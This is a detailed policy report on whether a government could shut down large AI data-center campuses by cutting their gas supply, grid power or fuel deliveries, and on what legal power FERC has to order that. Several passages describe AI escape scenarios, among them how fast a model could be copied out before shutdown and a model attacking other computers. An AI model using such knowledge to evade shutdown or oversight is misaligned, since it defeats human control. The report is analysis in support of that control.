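The largest recent failures of gas supply to US power plants happened during the winter storms of February 2021 and December 2022. FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reviewed both. In the 2021 storm, 1,045 generating units of all kinds shut down, lost output or failed to start. Gas supply problems caused a little over a quarter of those failures. In the 2022 storm, 1,702 units failed in these ways, and gas supply problems caused about a fifth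 of the failures.

So gas plants fail in large numbers when their fuel supply does, even with experienced operators trying to keep them running. But the reviews sorted the failures by cause and did not measure how long a typical plant kept going after its supply stopped. The storms also differ from a closed valve, which would cut off all new gas at once. In the storms, wells and processing plants froze over hours or days, so pressure fell gradually and some plants could keep running at reduced output. The calculation above is probably a better guide to timing, at least where the pipe's dimensions are public.

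### Who else would lose gas

When a utility stops serving one large customer, the neighbors generally have more gas available. The danger comes from closing a main that also serves other people.

Low pressure in a city gas system is dangerous because flames go out in boilers, water heaters and stoves. If the gas comes back, it can flow unburned into buildings, and older appliances may have nothing to stop it. The utility therefore has to shut off gas to every affected building, make the mains safe and refill them, then return to each building to check and relight the appliances. In January 2019, National Grid shut off gas to more than 7,000 customers in and around Newport, Rhode Island, after pressure dropped, and took about a week to restore service.

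A much bigger failure nearly happened during the December 2022 storm. Con Edison, which supplies gas to much of New York City, received too little pressure from its pipelines and had to feed in gas from its own LNG tanks. FERC and NERC warned that if the system had failed, restoring it would have taken months. Causing an outage like that to stop a data center would do terrible harm, particularly in winter.

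The three main sites differ in how easily an operator could avoid this:

- **Memphis.** MLGW could close xAI's own connection without touching the rest of the city's gas system. Closing the 16-inch main beside the site would be riskier, since other customers may depend on it.
- **Southaven.** If xAI buys from Texas Gas, then closing the main pipeline might also stop TVA's separate power plant in the city. The grid would lose a large generator just as xAI was looking for replacement power. Closing a lateral that served only xAI would avoid that.
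- **Abilene.** Energy Transfer built its 14-mile lateral to serve the campus. Closing it should leave other customers alone, unless the company has since connected some of them to it.

Even a clean closure would create some work for the pipeline company. Goldstein cites simulations in which starting and stopping gas turbines made the pressure in nearby pipes fluctuate. After a large campus stops burning gas, the company has to send the gas elsewhere, store it or take in less. A plant the size of Southaven could leave more than 400 million cubic feet a day without a buyer. Pipeline companies routinely handle large swings in demand, though, and would find this much easier to manage than a shortage.

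### Who else would lose computing

A dedicated lateral protects other gas customers but not the people who use the data center's computers. Anthropic's contract for about 325,000 chips at the two Colossus sites could be worth more than $40 billion by May 2029, according to Scientific American. If Southaven lost its gas, Anthropic would lose the use of any of those chips that run on Southaven's power, even if the government's complaint was only about Grok.

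Anthropic has other suppliers and could presumably move some of its work, but 325,000 spare chips would be very hard to find at short notice. Its customers, including businesses, might see slower service or outages. The US government could also be affected, since the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The grid may be able to power most or all of the existing Abilene campus, in which case OpenAI's users might notice nothing.

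### Sudden or gradual

A pipeline operator could reduce the flow in steps, for example by announcing a cut of a quarter every hour. The campus would then have time to save its work, warn its customers and shut down machines in a sensible order. If the campus also had a grid connection, the grid operator could prepare for the extra demand. A sudden trip at Abilene, by contrast, could shift up to 360 MW of load to the Texas grid with almost no warning.

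For an ordinary legal dispute with a cooperative operator, the gradual approach is better. A sudden stop would achieve little more, because companies that train large models regularly save copies of their progress, and losing power destroys only the work since the last save. The company could resume from that copy later or at another data center.

If the concern is a model escaping or an operator hiding it, however, even the half hour of gas in a lateral would be plenty of time, and batteries and stored fuel could extend it. One terabyte, about the size of the largest openly available models, takes roughly 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a big data center has much faster connections than that. A government would then want to close the valve at the campus fence with no notice, and would need to cut the site's network connections before the operator or the model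 could react.

### Starting again

To restart the turbines, the pipeline company would first have to restore pressure in the pipe. Refilling the New Mexico lateral from 500 to 900 psig at its full delivery rate would take about half an hour with the turbines off, and longer if they were drawing gas. If the pressure had dropped low enough to let air in, the company would have to clear it out before refilling the pipe.

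A gas turbine also needs electricity to start. A hybrid campus can take it from the grid, but an off-grid campus needs "black-start" equipment, usually a diesel generator or batteries, as the textbook chapter *Natural Gas Generators* explains. An operator that had used up its batteries and diesel trying to keep the computers on might have to wait for a delivery before restarting its turbines.

After that, the turbines start quickly. An LM2500 can go from cold to full output in about five minutes, while large heavy-duty turbines take 15 to 30. Combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, can take more than an hour. A well-maintained turbine fails to start less than once in 200 attempts, so a site with dozens of them should get nearly all of them running on the first attempt.

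The data center would then have to bring back its cooling, its network and its chips in stages, because switching everything on at once could trip the turbines again. The whole process would probably take hours, or a day or two if the sudden stop had damaged equipment. A government that wanted the computing to stay off would have to make sure nobody reopened the valve.

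## How long could a campus run on stored fuel, batteries or the grid?

Batteries could keep a large campus at full load for an hour or two, and a big diesel tank could keep part of it going for several days. After that, the campus would need either the grid or an enormous number of fuel trucks. Of the three main sites, only Southaven seems to depend on gas so heavily that cutting the supply would stop most of its computing within hours. But an operator that switched off nearly all its chips could keep the rest running much longer.

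### Batteries

Most data centers have batteries that carry the load for a few minutes while the backup generators start. xAI has bought much more battery capacity than that, in the form of Tesla's container-sized Megapacks. Colossus 1 has 150 MW of them to cover outages and periods of high demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*.

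Holbrook and colleagues report that the site's power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbine shafts and shortened their lives. xAI installed the batteries to smooth out those swings, and a battery that does this all day may not be fully charged when the gas stops.

The 150 MW figure is how fast the batteries can deliver energy, not how much they hold. Megapacks typically run for two to four hours at full power, so these probably store 300 to 600 megawatt-hours (MWh). If Colossus 1 uses about 300 MW, the batteries could power half of it for two to four hours, or all of it with another 150 MW from the grid.

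xAI was installing more than $375 million worth of Megapack batteries for Colossus 2 in November 2025, according to Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025). At an assumed price of $250 to $300 per kilowatt-hour of storage, $375 million would buy 1,250 to 1,500 MWh. Southaven's turbines could generate 1,775 MW in July, and the batteries could replace that output for only 40 to 50 minutes.

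The installation may be bigger by now. In March 2026 xAI said it was expanding its Memphis batteries enough to supply backup power to the entire city, according to Basenor's *xAI Building 1.2GW Power Plant to Run Its AI Supercomputer*, a post on a Tesla accessory seller's blog. xAI apparently didn't say how long the batteries could do so, and a battery that can power a city might last only two hours.

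Other gas-powered campuses have large batteries too. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds on-site power plants, said in July 2026 that its data center customers' batteries average half the capacity of their gas plants. At that ratio, a 360 MW plant would have 180 MW of batteries, enough to run half the campus for a few hours.

### Diesel generators

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators keep one or two days' worth and have contracts for more. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour.

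The best public evidence about stored fuel at an AI campus comes from Abilene, Texas. *Federal Operating Permit*, a draft from the state's air pollution regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), covers 62 emergency diesel generators of 2 to 3 MW each. They total about 170 MW, or 14% of the existing campus's planned 1.2 GW. That is far too little to run all the chips, so the generators may be mainly for cooling, networking and other equipment that has to stay on.

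The draft also covers 62 small diesel tanks, presumably one for each generator, but does not give their individual sizes. At full output the generators would burn about 12,000 gallons an hour. Twelve hours of fuel would take about 143,000 gallons, or 2,300 gallons per tank, and a tank that size would fit easily under or beside a generator.

There is also one larger tank, for which TCEQ gives two incompatible sizes. The equipment list gives its capacity as 40,000 barrels (1.68 million gallons), but a table of exemptions from federal rules gives it as less than 75 cubic meters (about 19,800 gallons). The larger size seems more likely because the tank has a floating roof, a feature of big tanks. TCEQ also uses the same sentence about a floating roof to exempt the 62 small tanks, so whoever prepared the table probably copied text without checking it. It is not clear whether Crusoe has built or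 filled the tank.

Federal rules limit how long emergency generators may run for testing and maintenance but not how long they may run in a real emergency. The operator would probably argue that losing both gas and grid power counts as an emergency.

Crusoe has asked to add 41 turbines and 18 generators at Abilene, according to Floodlight's investigation *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Global Energy Monitor lists 191 MW of diesel backup for the expansion, which is hard to reconcile with 18 generators because each would have to produce more than 10 MW, over three times as much as the largest existing ones. The 191 MW may include some of the generators already there, in which case the expansion would add much less backup than that.

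Diesel has a smaller role at off-grid sites that run on gas engines. The power company VoltaGrid has applied to build an engine plant for what is probably an OpenAI data center in Shackelford County. TCEQ describes the plant's diesel generators as black-start units, which restart a plant without outside power and would be little use for running the chips.

### Turbines that can switch to diesel

A dual-fuel turbine can burn natural gas or a liquid fuel such as diesel. It needs extra fuel nozzles, pumps and a tank, but it can switch fuels without stopping. An operator with enough diesel could therefore lose its gas supply with little disruption at first.

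Permit records suggest that diesel is a second fuel for only about half of the 360 MW of turbines at Abilene, although Global Energy Monitor lists it for all of them. The campus association applied to run the five GE Vernova LM2500s on diesel for up to 200 hours each in any 12-month period, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)*. These turbines produce 34.1 MW each, or 170.5 MW together. The application does not cover the other five turbines, which are Solar Titan 350s, and it was still pending when TCEQ published the summary.

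Two hundred hours is a little over eight days. If the operator ran the LM2500s one at a time, it could stay within the limit for 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks, at 34 MW. The limit is only a legal one, and an operator already defying a shutdown order might not comply with its air permit either.

The amount of fuel is a harder limit. The five LM2500s would burn about 12,000 gallons of diesel an hour, about as much as the 62 generators. If the big tank holds 40,000 barrels and can feed both groups, it could run all 340 MW or so for almost three days, or either group alone for about six. If it holds less than 19,800 gallons, it would run everything for under an hour, and the generators would then depend on their own small tanks.

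MDEQ's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) describes the temporary turbines at Southaven as gas-fired machines on flatbed trailers. This doesn't rule out diesel, because some trailer-mounted turbines come in dual-fuel versions, but there is no public sign of large diesel tanks at Southaven or at Colossus 1. The air permits for the permanent turbines at each site should show whether those turbines may burn diesel, since such permits normally specify the allowed fuels.

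### How much fuel a whole plant would need

At full output, Abilene's 360 MW of turbines burn 3,600 MMBtu of gas an hour. A gallon of diesel contains about 0.138 MMBtu, so replacing that gas would take about 26,000 gallons of diesel an hour. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) contains less energy, about 0.082 MMBtu per gallon, so the turbines would need about 44,000 gallons of it an hour.

The table scales these figures up to Southaven's capacity in July, assuming a truck carries 8,000 gallons of diesel, 10,000 gallons of LNG or 400 MMBtu of compressed gas.

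| | 360 MW | 1,775 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel per hour | 26,000 gallons | 129,000 gallons |
| Diesel per day | 630,000 gallons | 3.1 million gallons |
| Diesel trucks per day | 80 | 390 |
| LNG per hour | 44,000 gallons | 217,000 gallons |
| LNG per day | 1.06 million gallons | 5.2 million gallons |
| LNG trucks per day | 105 | 520 |
| Compressed gas trucks per day | 216 | 1,065 |

The diesel rows assume that every turbine can burn diesel, but some at Abilene cannot, and perhaps none at Southaven can. Any gas turbine, engine or fuel cell can use LNG or compressed gas once the operator has warmed the LNG back into a gas or lowered the pressure of the compressed gas.

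Holbrook and colleagues list stored LNG as one way a campus could survive a pipeline failure, but none of the three main sites is known to have any. A tank big enough to run 360 MW for three days would hold more than three million gallons. It would be hard to hide, and the operator would need permits and probably years to build it.

### Resupply by road

A 360 MW plant running on trucked LNG would need a delivery every 14 minutes, day and night. If each truck took an hour to unload, five would be unloading at any time. That would be difficult but possible for an operator that had prepared. At Southaven, a truck would have to arrive every three minutes, with about 22 unloading at once. It is hard to see how anyone could arrange that after the gas had stopped.

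Finding the LNG would be at least as hard. Plants that make LNG for trucks often produce around 100,000 gallons a day, so even the 360 MW power plant would need the output of about ten. Diesel is much easier to buy. Southaven's 3.1 million gallons a day would be about 2% of the diesel and heating oil the United States uses, and Abilene's turbines would need about 0.4%.

The cost of diesel would probably not stop an operator from running on it. At $6 a gallon, diesel for 360 MW would cost $3.8 million a day. SemiAnalysis estimates that a data center of that size could bring in nearly $100 million a day, and even a tenth of that would pay for the fuel.

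A campus that relied on trucked gas while it waited for its pipeline may still have the unloading equipment. But these deliveries are better suited to a campus's early stages than to a gigawatt of turbines, because a truckload of compressed gas holds only about half as much energy as a truckload of LNG.

Trucks are also the easiest of these fallbacks for a government to interrupt. They use public roads and arrive at a few gates, so police could turn them back without entering the campus. A government that closed the pipeline but let the trucks through would lose much of the benefit, at least at a smaller site.

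### A grid connection

Unlike stored fuel, a grid connection doesn't run out, and the evidence that Abilene runs mainly on the grid has become stronger. In January 2025 the developer, Crusoe, told the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, that its turbines would provide "primary and backup power", according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Crusoe has since told Floodlight that the turbines will be for backup only. A thermal image taken by Floodlight's reporters in late March showed one of the ten turbines running. A single image could have caught an unusual moment, but it is consistent with what Crusoe told them.

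According to Teslarati, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that speaks for the project locally, said in 2025 that the remaining turbines at Colossus 1 would also become backups once the second substation was connected that fall. This supports the view that the site now has its full 300 MW from the grid, although the Chamber was describing a plan.

A campus that has lost its gas can't get a bigger grid connection on demand. MLGW's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that power lines can carry only a limited load without endangering service to other customers, and that the utility is legally required to study each request. Colossus 2 would probably be limited to the connection it had when the gas stopped.

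Some grid connections provide no backup. Holbrook and colleagues describe export-only sites, which may sell surplus power to the grid but may not import any. Under that rule, such a campus would shut down when its gas supply stopped. Its wires could still carry power inward, so the grid operator would have to make sure its equipment blocked imports.

### Replacing diesel with gas

A government that cuts off a campus's gas still has to deal with the diesel already stored on site. Some data centers, however, are now replacing backup diesel with pipeline gas. The pipeline company Williams has a 13-year contract to provide a large data center customer in the Northeast with up to 164 million cubic feet a day of capacity on its Transco pipeline. The gas will back up existing data centers, and Williams (2026) expects the service to start by the end of the year.

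At the usual heat rate, that much gas would run about 680 MW of turbines. Getting the same energy from diesel would take 1.2 million gallons a day. DiChristopher and Staines report that the project will cost only about $50 million and that Williams expects to offer the arrangement to other data centers. In Virginia, Washington Gas has signed an agreement to supply backup generators at a much smaller 15 MW data center.

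Using the pipeline as storage makes sense for an ordinary power cut, when the pipeline still works. But Williams controls the stored gas and could close the valve. A government that wanted to stop such a site could have Williams shut off the backup gas first, which would have no effect while the site had grid power, and then have the utility cut the electricity. The site would then have only its batteries and the gas left in the customer's own pipes.

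Other companies are doing without backup power. Microsoft chose the site of its Fairwater data center in Atlanta partly because the grid there is reliable, which it says lets it leave out on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips. Cutting grid power would stop those chips immediately. If more developers make the same choice, new grid-powered campuses will be easier to shut down than old ones.

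### Putting all the power into one cluster

Switching off most of the campus would stretch stored fuel, just as it would stretch the gas left in a lateral. Suppose each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking:

| What the operator keeps running | Power | Diesel per day | How long 1,250 MWh of batteries would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 200 MW | 336,000 gallons | 6 hours |
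| 10,000 chips | 20 MW | 33,600 gallons | 2.6 days |
| 100 chips | 0.2 MW | 336 gallons | 8 months |

The last figure is unrealistic because big batteries use some power to run and would lose much of their charge over eight months. But one truckload of diesel would run a suitable generator for those 100 chips for more than three weeks. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four truckloads a day, which a determined operator could arrange if nobody stopped the trucks.

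Saving fuel this way does little for training, because a given amount of energy supports roughly the same amount of computing whether the operator uses it in an hour or a week. Three days of diesel at 340 MW would give Abilene about as much training as 20 hours at its full 1.2 GW. The batteries at Colossus 2 hold less than an hour of energy at Southaven's July capacity. An operator could finish a run that was nearly done, but not one with months left.

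Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than a large training run, so a model that was attacking other computers could do much more harm in another three days, or an operator could use the time to copy it elsewhere. A gas cut is therefore much better at stopping a large training run than at stopping an existing model.

A small grid connection is more useful for training than stored fuel, because it can supply power for months. A 150 MW connection would run 75,000 of these chips indefinitely, which may be enough to train a frontier model. A partial gas supply would have the same effect. If the pipeline company cut deliveries to a quarter of the normal amount, the operator would probably shut down three quarters of its turbines and run the rest near full power, because modern turbines pollute much more at low output.

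The operator may not be able to send all its emergency power to one cluster, because emergency generators are often wired to serve particular buildings or pieces of equipment. Engineers would also have to adapt a training run to fewer chips and restart it. Unless the operator had planned for a gas cut and solved both problems in advance, it might use up much of its stored energy while working on them.

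### Which campuses would stop

The estimates below are for how long a campus could keep most of its computing running. They assume that no fuel trucks get through and that the operator doesn't reserve its power for a small cluster.

| Campus | If only the gas stops | If the gas and the grid both stop |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven (Colossus 2) | Stops within about two hours, counting the batteries and the gas left in a long lateral | About the same, unless its grid connection is larger than it appears |
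| OpenAI, Shackelford County | Stops within hours | The same, since it has no grid connection |
| Memphis (Colossus 1) | Half or more keeps running indefinitely | Half could run on batteries for two to four hours |
| Abilene, existing campus | At least 70% keeps running indefinitely, and probably all of it | Most stops once the gas in the lateral runs out; diesel could power 14% to 28% for up to several days |
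| Abilene, planned expansion | Most stops within hours if it is off-grid | The same, with some diesel backup |

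## Could the federal energy regulator order a pipeline to stop delivering?

FERC probably could not order a pipeline to stop delivering unless gas or pipeline space was already scarce. It decides whether a company may build an interstate pipeline or stop serving a customer, but its main statute does not let it close a working line because of how a customer uses the gas. It can delay a new line for many months, as it did in 2026 to the pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

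Among the three main sites, FERC's authority is most likely to matter at Southaven, because a city utility supplies Memphis and an intrastate lateral serves Abilene.

### What the Natural Gas Act allows

Congress passed the Natural Gas Act in 1938 because states could not regulate pipelines that crossed their borders. The act covers interstate transport and wholesale sales, and leaves gas production and local distribution to the states. The Federal Power Commission enforced it until 1977, when FERC took over.

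Most of FERC's power over pipelines comes from a few sections:

- Under section 7(c), a company needs a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" before it builds or operates an interstate pipeline. FERC can attach reasonable conditions to the certificate.
- Under section 7(b), a company may not abandon a pipeline, or any service it provides, without FERC's approval. FERC has to hold a hearing, which can be on paper, and find either that the gas supply is too depleted to continue or that the public convenience and necessity permit the company to stop.
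- Sections 4 and 5 require rates and practices to be just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. FERC can replace an existing practice under section 5, but it must first show that the practice is unlawful.

The Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976) suggests that "public convenience and necessity" does not extend to protecting the public from a dangerous AI system. The NAACP had asked the commission to ban job discrimination at the companies it regulated. The Court held that a similar phrase in the gas and power laws, "public interest", is not a general license to promote the public welfare. It takes its meaning from the purpose of those laws, which is mainly to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could deal with discrimination only so far as it affected matters like the rates customers paid. Closing a pipeline to stop a training run would be even further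 from that purpose.

The emergency provisions don't give FERC this power either, because they exist to keep gas flowing. Section 7(c) lets FERC issue a temporary certificate without notice or a hearing to maintain adequate service, but it has no equivalent for stopping service. eCFR's *Interstate Pipeline Blanket Certificates*, the current text of FERC's rules for smaller projects, defines an emergency as a sudden loss of gas supply or capacity that requires the company to restore service immediately.

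FERC used a temporary certificate this way in 2021. A federal appeals court had canceled the certificate of the Spire STL Pipeline, which was already carrying gas to the St. Louis area, because FERC had not properly established that the line was needed. FERC issued the temporary certificate before the ruling took effect, and the gas kept flowing. A lateral that served only a data center would have a weaker case for a temporary certificate, since no homes would lose heat without it, but someone would first have to win a court case canceling its original certificate.

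### Why a pipeline company could not simply volunteer

Even if the owner of an interstate pipeline agreed with the government that a campus was dangerous and wanted to stop serving it, the abandonment rule would be an obstacle. Congress wrote the rule to protect customers whose homes and businesses had come to depend on a gas supply, but it also protects data centers.

FERC has relaxed the rule for transport contracts. It generally gives approval in advance for a pipeline to stop service when a contract expires, although many long-term firm customers have the right to keep their capacity by matching the best competing offer. The pipeline has to deliver for as long as the contract runs, which is 13 years for Williams's backup-gas contract.

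A pipeline could ask FERC for permission to abandon the lateral itself. FERC has a faster procedure for some abandonments, but the campus operator could protest. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), the request would then become a full application unless the operator withdrew its protest or FERC dismissed it. A full application could take many months.

The pipeline company would have somewhat more freedom to stop deliveries if the campus had interruptible service, but it would still have to apply the same rules to all its customers. Cutting off one campus while similar customers kept their gas would probably be undue discrimination. FERC can fine a company more than $1.5 million a day for each violation, and the campus could also sue.

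Pipeline tariffs allow some stoppages, for example when a customer doesn't pay its bills or when a line needs urgent repair. Most also have a force majeure clause, which excuses the pipeline company from delivering when events beyond its control prevent it. These events commonly include government orders. So a pipeline company might be willing to stop delivering, but its lawyers would want an order from somebody with the authority to issue one.

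Unlike the pipeline company, a company that sells gas to the campus would be limited mainly by its contract if it wanted to stop selling, because FERC no longer controls most gas sales. The campus could then buy from another seller and use the same pipeline, so a government that wants to stop the turbines has to stop the transport.

### Rationing gas in the 1970s

The best precedent for a federal cut-off comes from the gas shortages of the 1970s. Federal price controls had discouraged companies from producing gas for the interstate market, and pipelines could not deliver everything they had promised. In 1971 the Federal Power Commission told pipelines that expected shortages to file curtailment plans.

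United Gas Pipe Line, which supplied much of the Gulf Coast, was one of them. Louisiana Power & Light bought gas directly from United to run its power plants, and it objected that the commission had no authority over those deliveries. The Natural Gas Act gives the commission control of sales for resale, such as a sale to a city gas utility, but Louisiana Power & Light was burning the gas itself.

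The utility won in the court of appeals, but the Supreme Court reversed in *FPC v. Louisiana Power & Light* (1972). The Court held that the commission's authority over interstate transport was separate from its authority over sales. The exemption for direct sales kept the commission from setting their price, but not from deciding how a pipeline should share out scarce gas. Without that power, the pipeline might have had to cut off cities while it kept supplying factories.

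Louisiana Power & Light also argued that the commission could not reduce deliveries without the hearing and findings required by section 7(b), the abandonment rule. The Court allowed the commission to handle curtailment plans as changes to a pipeline's tariff instead, which let the plans take effect much sooner.

In 1973 the commission published a ranking for these plans. Homes and small businesses ranked highest, so they would lose gas last. Larger businesses and factories that needed gas for their industrial processes came next, followed by most other industrial uses. Large users who burned gas as "boiler fuel" but could burn something else ranked near the bottom, and interruptible customers ranked below them.

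An AI campus would have ranked very low. The commission's definition of boiler fuel included gas burned in turbines to make electricity, and its largest category for firm customers started at 3 million cubic feet a day. At the usual heat rate, that much gas runs a 12.5 MW plant, slightly less than the output of one of the smallest turbines at Southaven. The commission also counted a user as able to switch fuels even if it had not installed the equipment, so a campus could not have improved its ranking by not buying diesel tanks.

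### From end use to contracts

The commission could ration gas this way partly because pipelines used to own most of the gas they carried. They bought it from producers and sold it to utilities and factories. FERC began to open the pipelines to other sellers in 1985, and in 1992 it required pipelines to separate their sales business from transport. Customers now mostly buy gas from producers or traders and pay the pipeline to carry it.

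In 1978, Congress wrote some end-use priorities into law to protect homes, schools, hospitals and farms. In *City of Mesa v. FERC* (1993), a case about El Paso Natural Gas's pipeline to Arizona and other western states, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted FERC's view that those priorities apply when gas supplies are short, not when a pipeline lacks the capacity to carry the gas.

When space runs short, most interstate pipelines today first cut deliveries to customers with interruptible contracts. They then reduce deliveries to customers with firm contracts, usually in proportion to the capacity each has booked. A data center with firm service therefore has broadly the same priority as a city gas utility that also has it. Under the 1973 ranking, the data center would have lost its gas long before the city did.

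### Could FERC revive the old ranking for AI campuses?

In a real shortage, FERC might order a pipeline to stop delivering to a data center's power plant. *Louisiana Power & Light* is still good law, and it covers almost exactly this kind of customer, a large user that takes gas directly from an interstate pipeline to generate electricity. FERC could find under section 5 that sharing cuts equally between data centers and homes had become unreasonable, and order pipelines to put data centers last. Pipelines could then apply the new ranking within hours whenever gas ran short. But writing the ranking would take months or years, and data center companies would certainly challenge it.

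The legal case for ordering a cutoff is much weaker without a gas shortage. The commission's old power was to share out scarce gas, and cutting off a campus while the pipeline had plenty would not benefit anyone else. The government could argue that the 1972 decision gives FERC authority over all interstate deliveries, and that section 5 covers any pipeline practice that harms the public. A court would probably answer that Congress gave FERC a way to allocate gas and never mentioned computing. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has also required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

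FERC might wait for a shortage with another cause, such as a winter storm. Even then, a proportional cut would leave a campus with much of its gas, and the timing would depend on the weather.

Before a pipeline is built, FERC has more legal freedom to consider how a customer will use the gas. In *FPC v. Transcontinental Gas Pipe Line* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the commission's refusal to let a pipeline carry gas that Consolidated Edison had bought for a New York power plant. One of the commission's reasons was that burning gas under boilers was an inferior use. FERC hasn't applied that reasoning to AI campuses, and its current policy, from 1999, gives most weight to whether a pipeline has customers and whom it would harm. Even so, FERC could more easily defend a refusal based on wasteful use of gas than one based on the dangers of AI.

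### The Green Chile pipeline

The Green Chile Project is the best recent example of what FERC can do to a data center's gas supply before a pipeline is built. Its lateral would connect Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, to the interstate pipeline system. Energy Transfer's Transwestern Pipeline Company applied to FERC on January 29, 2026.

#### A fast approval that failed

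Transwestern used FERC's blanket certificate program, which lets interstate pipelines build smaller projects without an individual certificate. The cheapest projects need no decision from FERC. More expensive ones go through a "prior notice" procedure, in which FERC announces the project and almost anyone can protest within 60 days. If nobody does, the pipeline is authorized to proceed the day after the 60 days end.

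Green Chile barely qualified as a prior-notice project. Transwestern estimated its cost at $60.2 million, according to the Federal Register notice. The normal limit for such projects was $41.1 million, but FERC had temporarily raised it to $61.65 million in June 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Proposes Increased Cost Limits and Other Changes* (2026). Without the temporary increase, Transwestern would have needed an individual certificate from the start.

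The company wanted to start construction on April 15, two days after the deadline for protests, and finish by August. But on March 20 the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in its protest to FERC that Transwestern needed about a mile of that land and had not said whether the pipeline could go around it.

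FERC's own staff protested the proposed pipeline on April 13, the last possible day. A community organizer who opposed the pipeline called this "nearly unheard of". According to FERC's *Transwestern Pipeline Company, LLC; Notice of Staff Protest* (2026), staff protested because the company had not supplied a finding from New Mexico's historic preservation office that the work would not affect historic properties. According to KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026), the state office received the request to review the project a day after the protest and normally has 30 days to respond.

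The parties also had 30 days after the deadline to resolve the protests. Oracle and Transwestern asked for more time, but lawyers for the Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity replied that FERC's rules did not allow an extension. Those two groups had also protested, together with Food & Water Watch, so even if FERC's staff had been satisfied, the three groups could have forced a full review as long as their protest raised a substantive issue.

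A public agency worried about a campus could easily use this procedure. To protest a new lateral, it would need only a specific, relevant objection to the pipeline, though an objection to the AI itself might not count.

#### Fuel cells and federal land

In late April, while another federal agency was slowing the pipeline down, the US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved about 16 miles of the route, which crosses mostly federal land. It used emergency procedures that cut the environmental review from a year to 14 days, according to Kiowa County Press' *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for New Mexico data center*.

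Project Jupiter switched to fuel cells at about the same time. Opponents told FERC that the switch made the need for the pipeline "uncertain at best", but this argument is weak because the fuel cells would run on the same gas. Holbrook and colleagues say permitting delays caused the switch to less polluting equipment, and they list the pipeline delays as a separate problem.

The new equipment may need less gas, though. Public Citizen described the original plan as nearly 3,000 MW of generation, but the lateral's 400,000 Dth a day would run only about 1,670 MW of turbines at the usual heat rate. The plan must have included either a lot of spare capacity or more efficient machines. Fuel cells with a heat rate of about 7,000 Btu per kWh could produce nearly 2,400 MW from the same gas.

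#### The longer review

In July, New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused a request to reconsider. She cited environmental concerns and the small amount of revenue for the state, according to D'Ammassa (2026), *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*. Transwestern's August filings showed that it expected the pipeline to open late, in 2027.

The state's refusal may not be final. A FERC certificate lets a pipeline company take land by eminent domain if the owner won't sell, and the Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that this can include state-owned land. If FERC approves Green Chile, Transwestern could probably go to court to get the mile of state land it needs.

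FERC (2026) still listed the project's application as pending on September 24. That list excludes blanket projects, which confirms that Green Chile had moved to the slower, individual process.

FERC's staff then produced an environmental assessment, which New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, criticized on October 5. His main complaint, according to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026), was that FERC had assessed the pipeline without counting the pollution from Project Jupiter. Torrez argued that the pipeline and Project Jupiter had no use without each other.

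Torrez is probably right about the facts, but the law has become less favorable to this argument. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing one project generally doesn't have to study the environmental effects of separate projects that it does not regulate. FERC has authority over the pipeline but not the data center. Torrez's best reply would be that a lateral with a single customer is part of the same project.

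FERC had not decided by early October, more than eight months after Transwestern applied. It has since announced that it unanimously approved a group of gas projects, which may have included Green Chile. Either way, the campus missed its August 2026 target for pipeline gas.

This delay is substantial for a government that wants to stop a new off-grid campus. But FERC caused it by asking for ordinary paperwork, and the company could have avoided part of it by sending its historic preservation request earlier. A missing document in a new application would not have interrupted gas from a pipeline that was already running.

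### How long FERC's procedures take

Curtailment during a shortage is the only fast procedure for stopping an existing service. The table combines legal deadlines with recent cases. The figures for contested abandonments and section 5 cases are rough estimates because FERC has no fixed deadline for either.

| Procedure | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Blanket project that needs no FERC decision | Usually 45 days' notice to landowners before construction |
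| Prior-notice project without a protest | About 70 days from application |
| Prior-notice project with an unresolved protest | About 100 days, then a full certificate review |
| Full certificate review | Roughly 8 to 15 months |
| Temporary certificate to maintain service | Days, if FERC acts urgently |
| Contested abandonment | Many months, possibly more than a year |
| Section 5 case to change a pipeline's practices | Often more than a year |
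| Curtailment under an existing tariff | Hours, but only when gas or space is short |

Two large expansions in the Southeast suggest how long a full review takes. FERC was already working on the environmental review for Kinder Morgan's two projects in September 2025 and approved both on July 31, 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Green-Lights $5.2B Kinder Morgan Southeast Gas Push* (2026). The two projects include about 500 miles of pipe. The review of Transco's Southeast expansion took about 15 months, from October 2024 to January 2026.

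Shorter pipelines are not always approved much faster. In late September 2026, FERC still listed Columbia Gulf's 41-mile Pulaski Project in Kentucky as pending, more than 11 months after the company applied.

Opponents can also challenge an approval in court. They have 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider, and if it doesn't act within another 30, they can go to a federal appeals court. Environmental groups challenged the Transco approval in one in April 2026, as the Sierra Club's *Joint Petition for Review* (2026) shows. A ruling can take another year or more.

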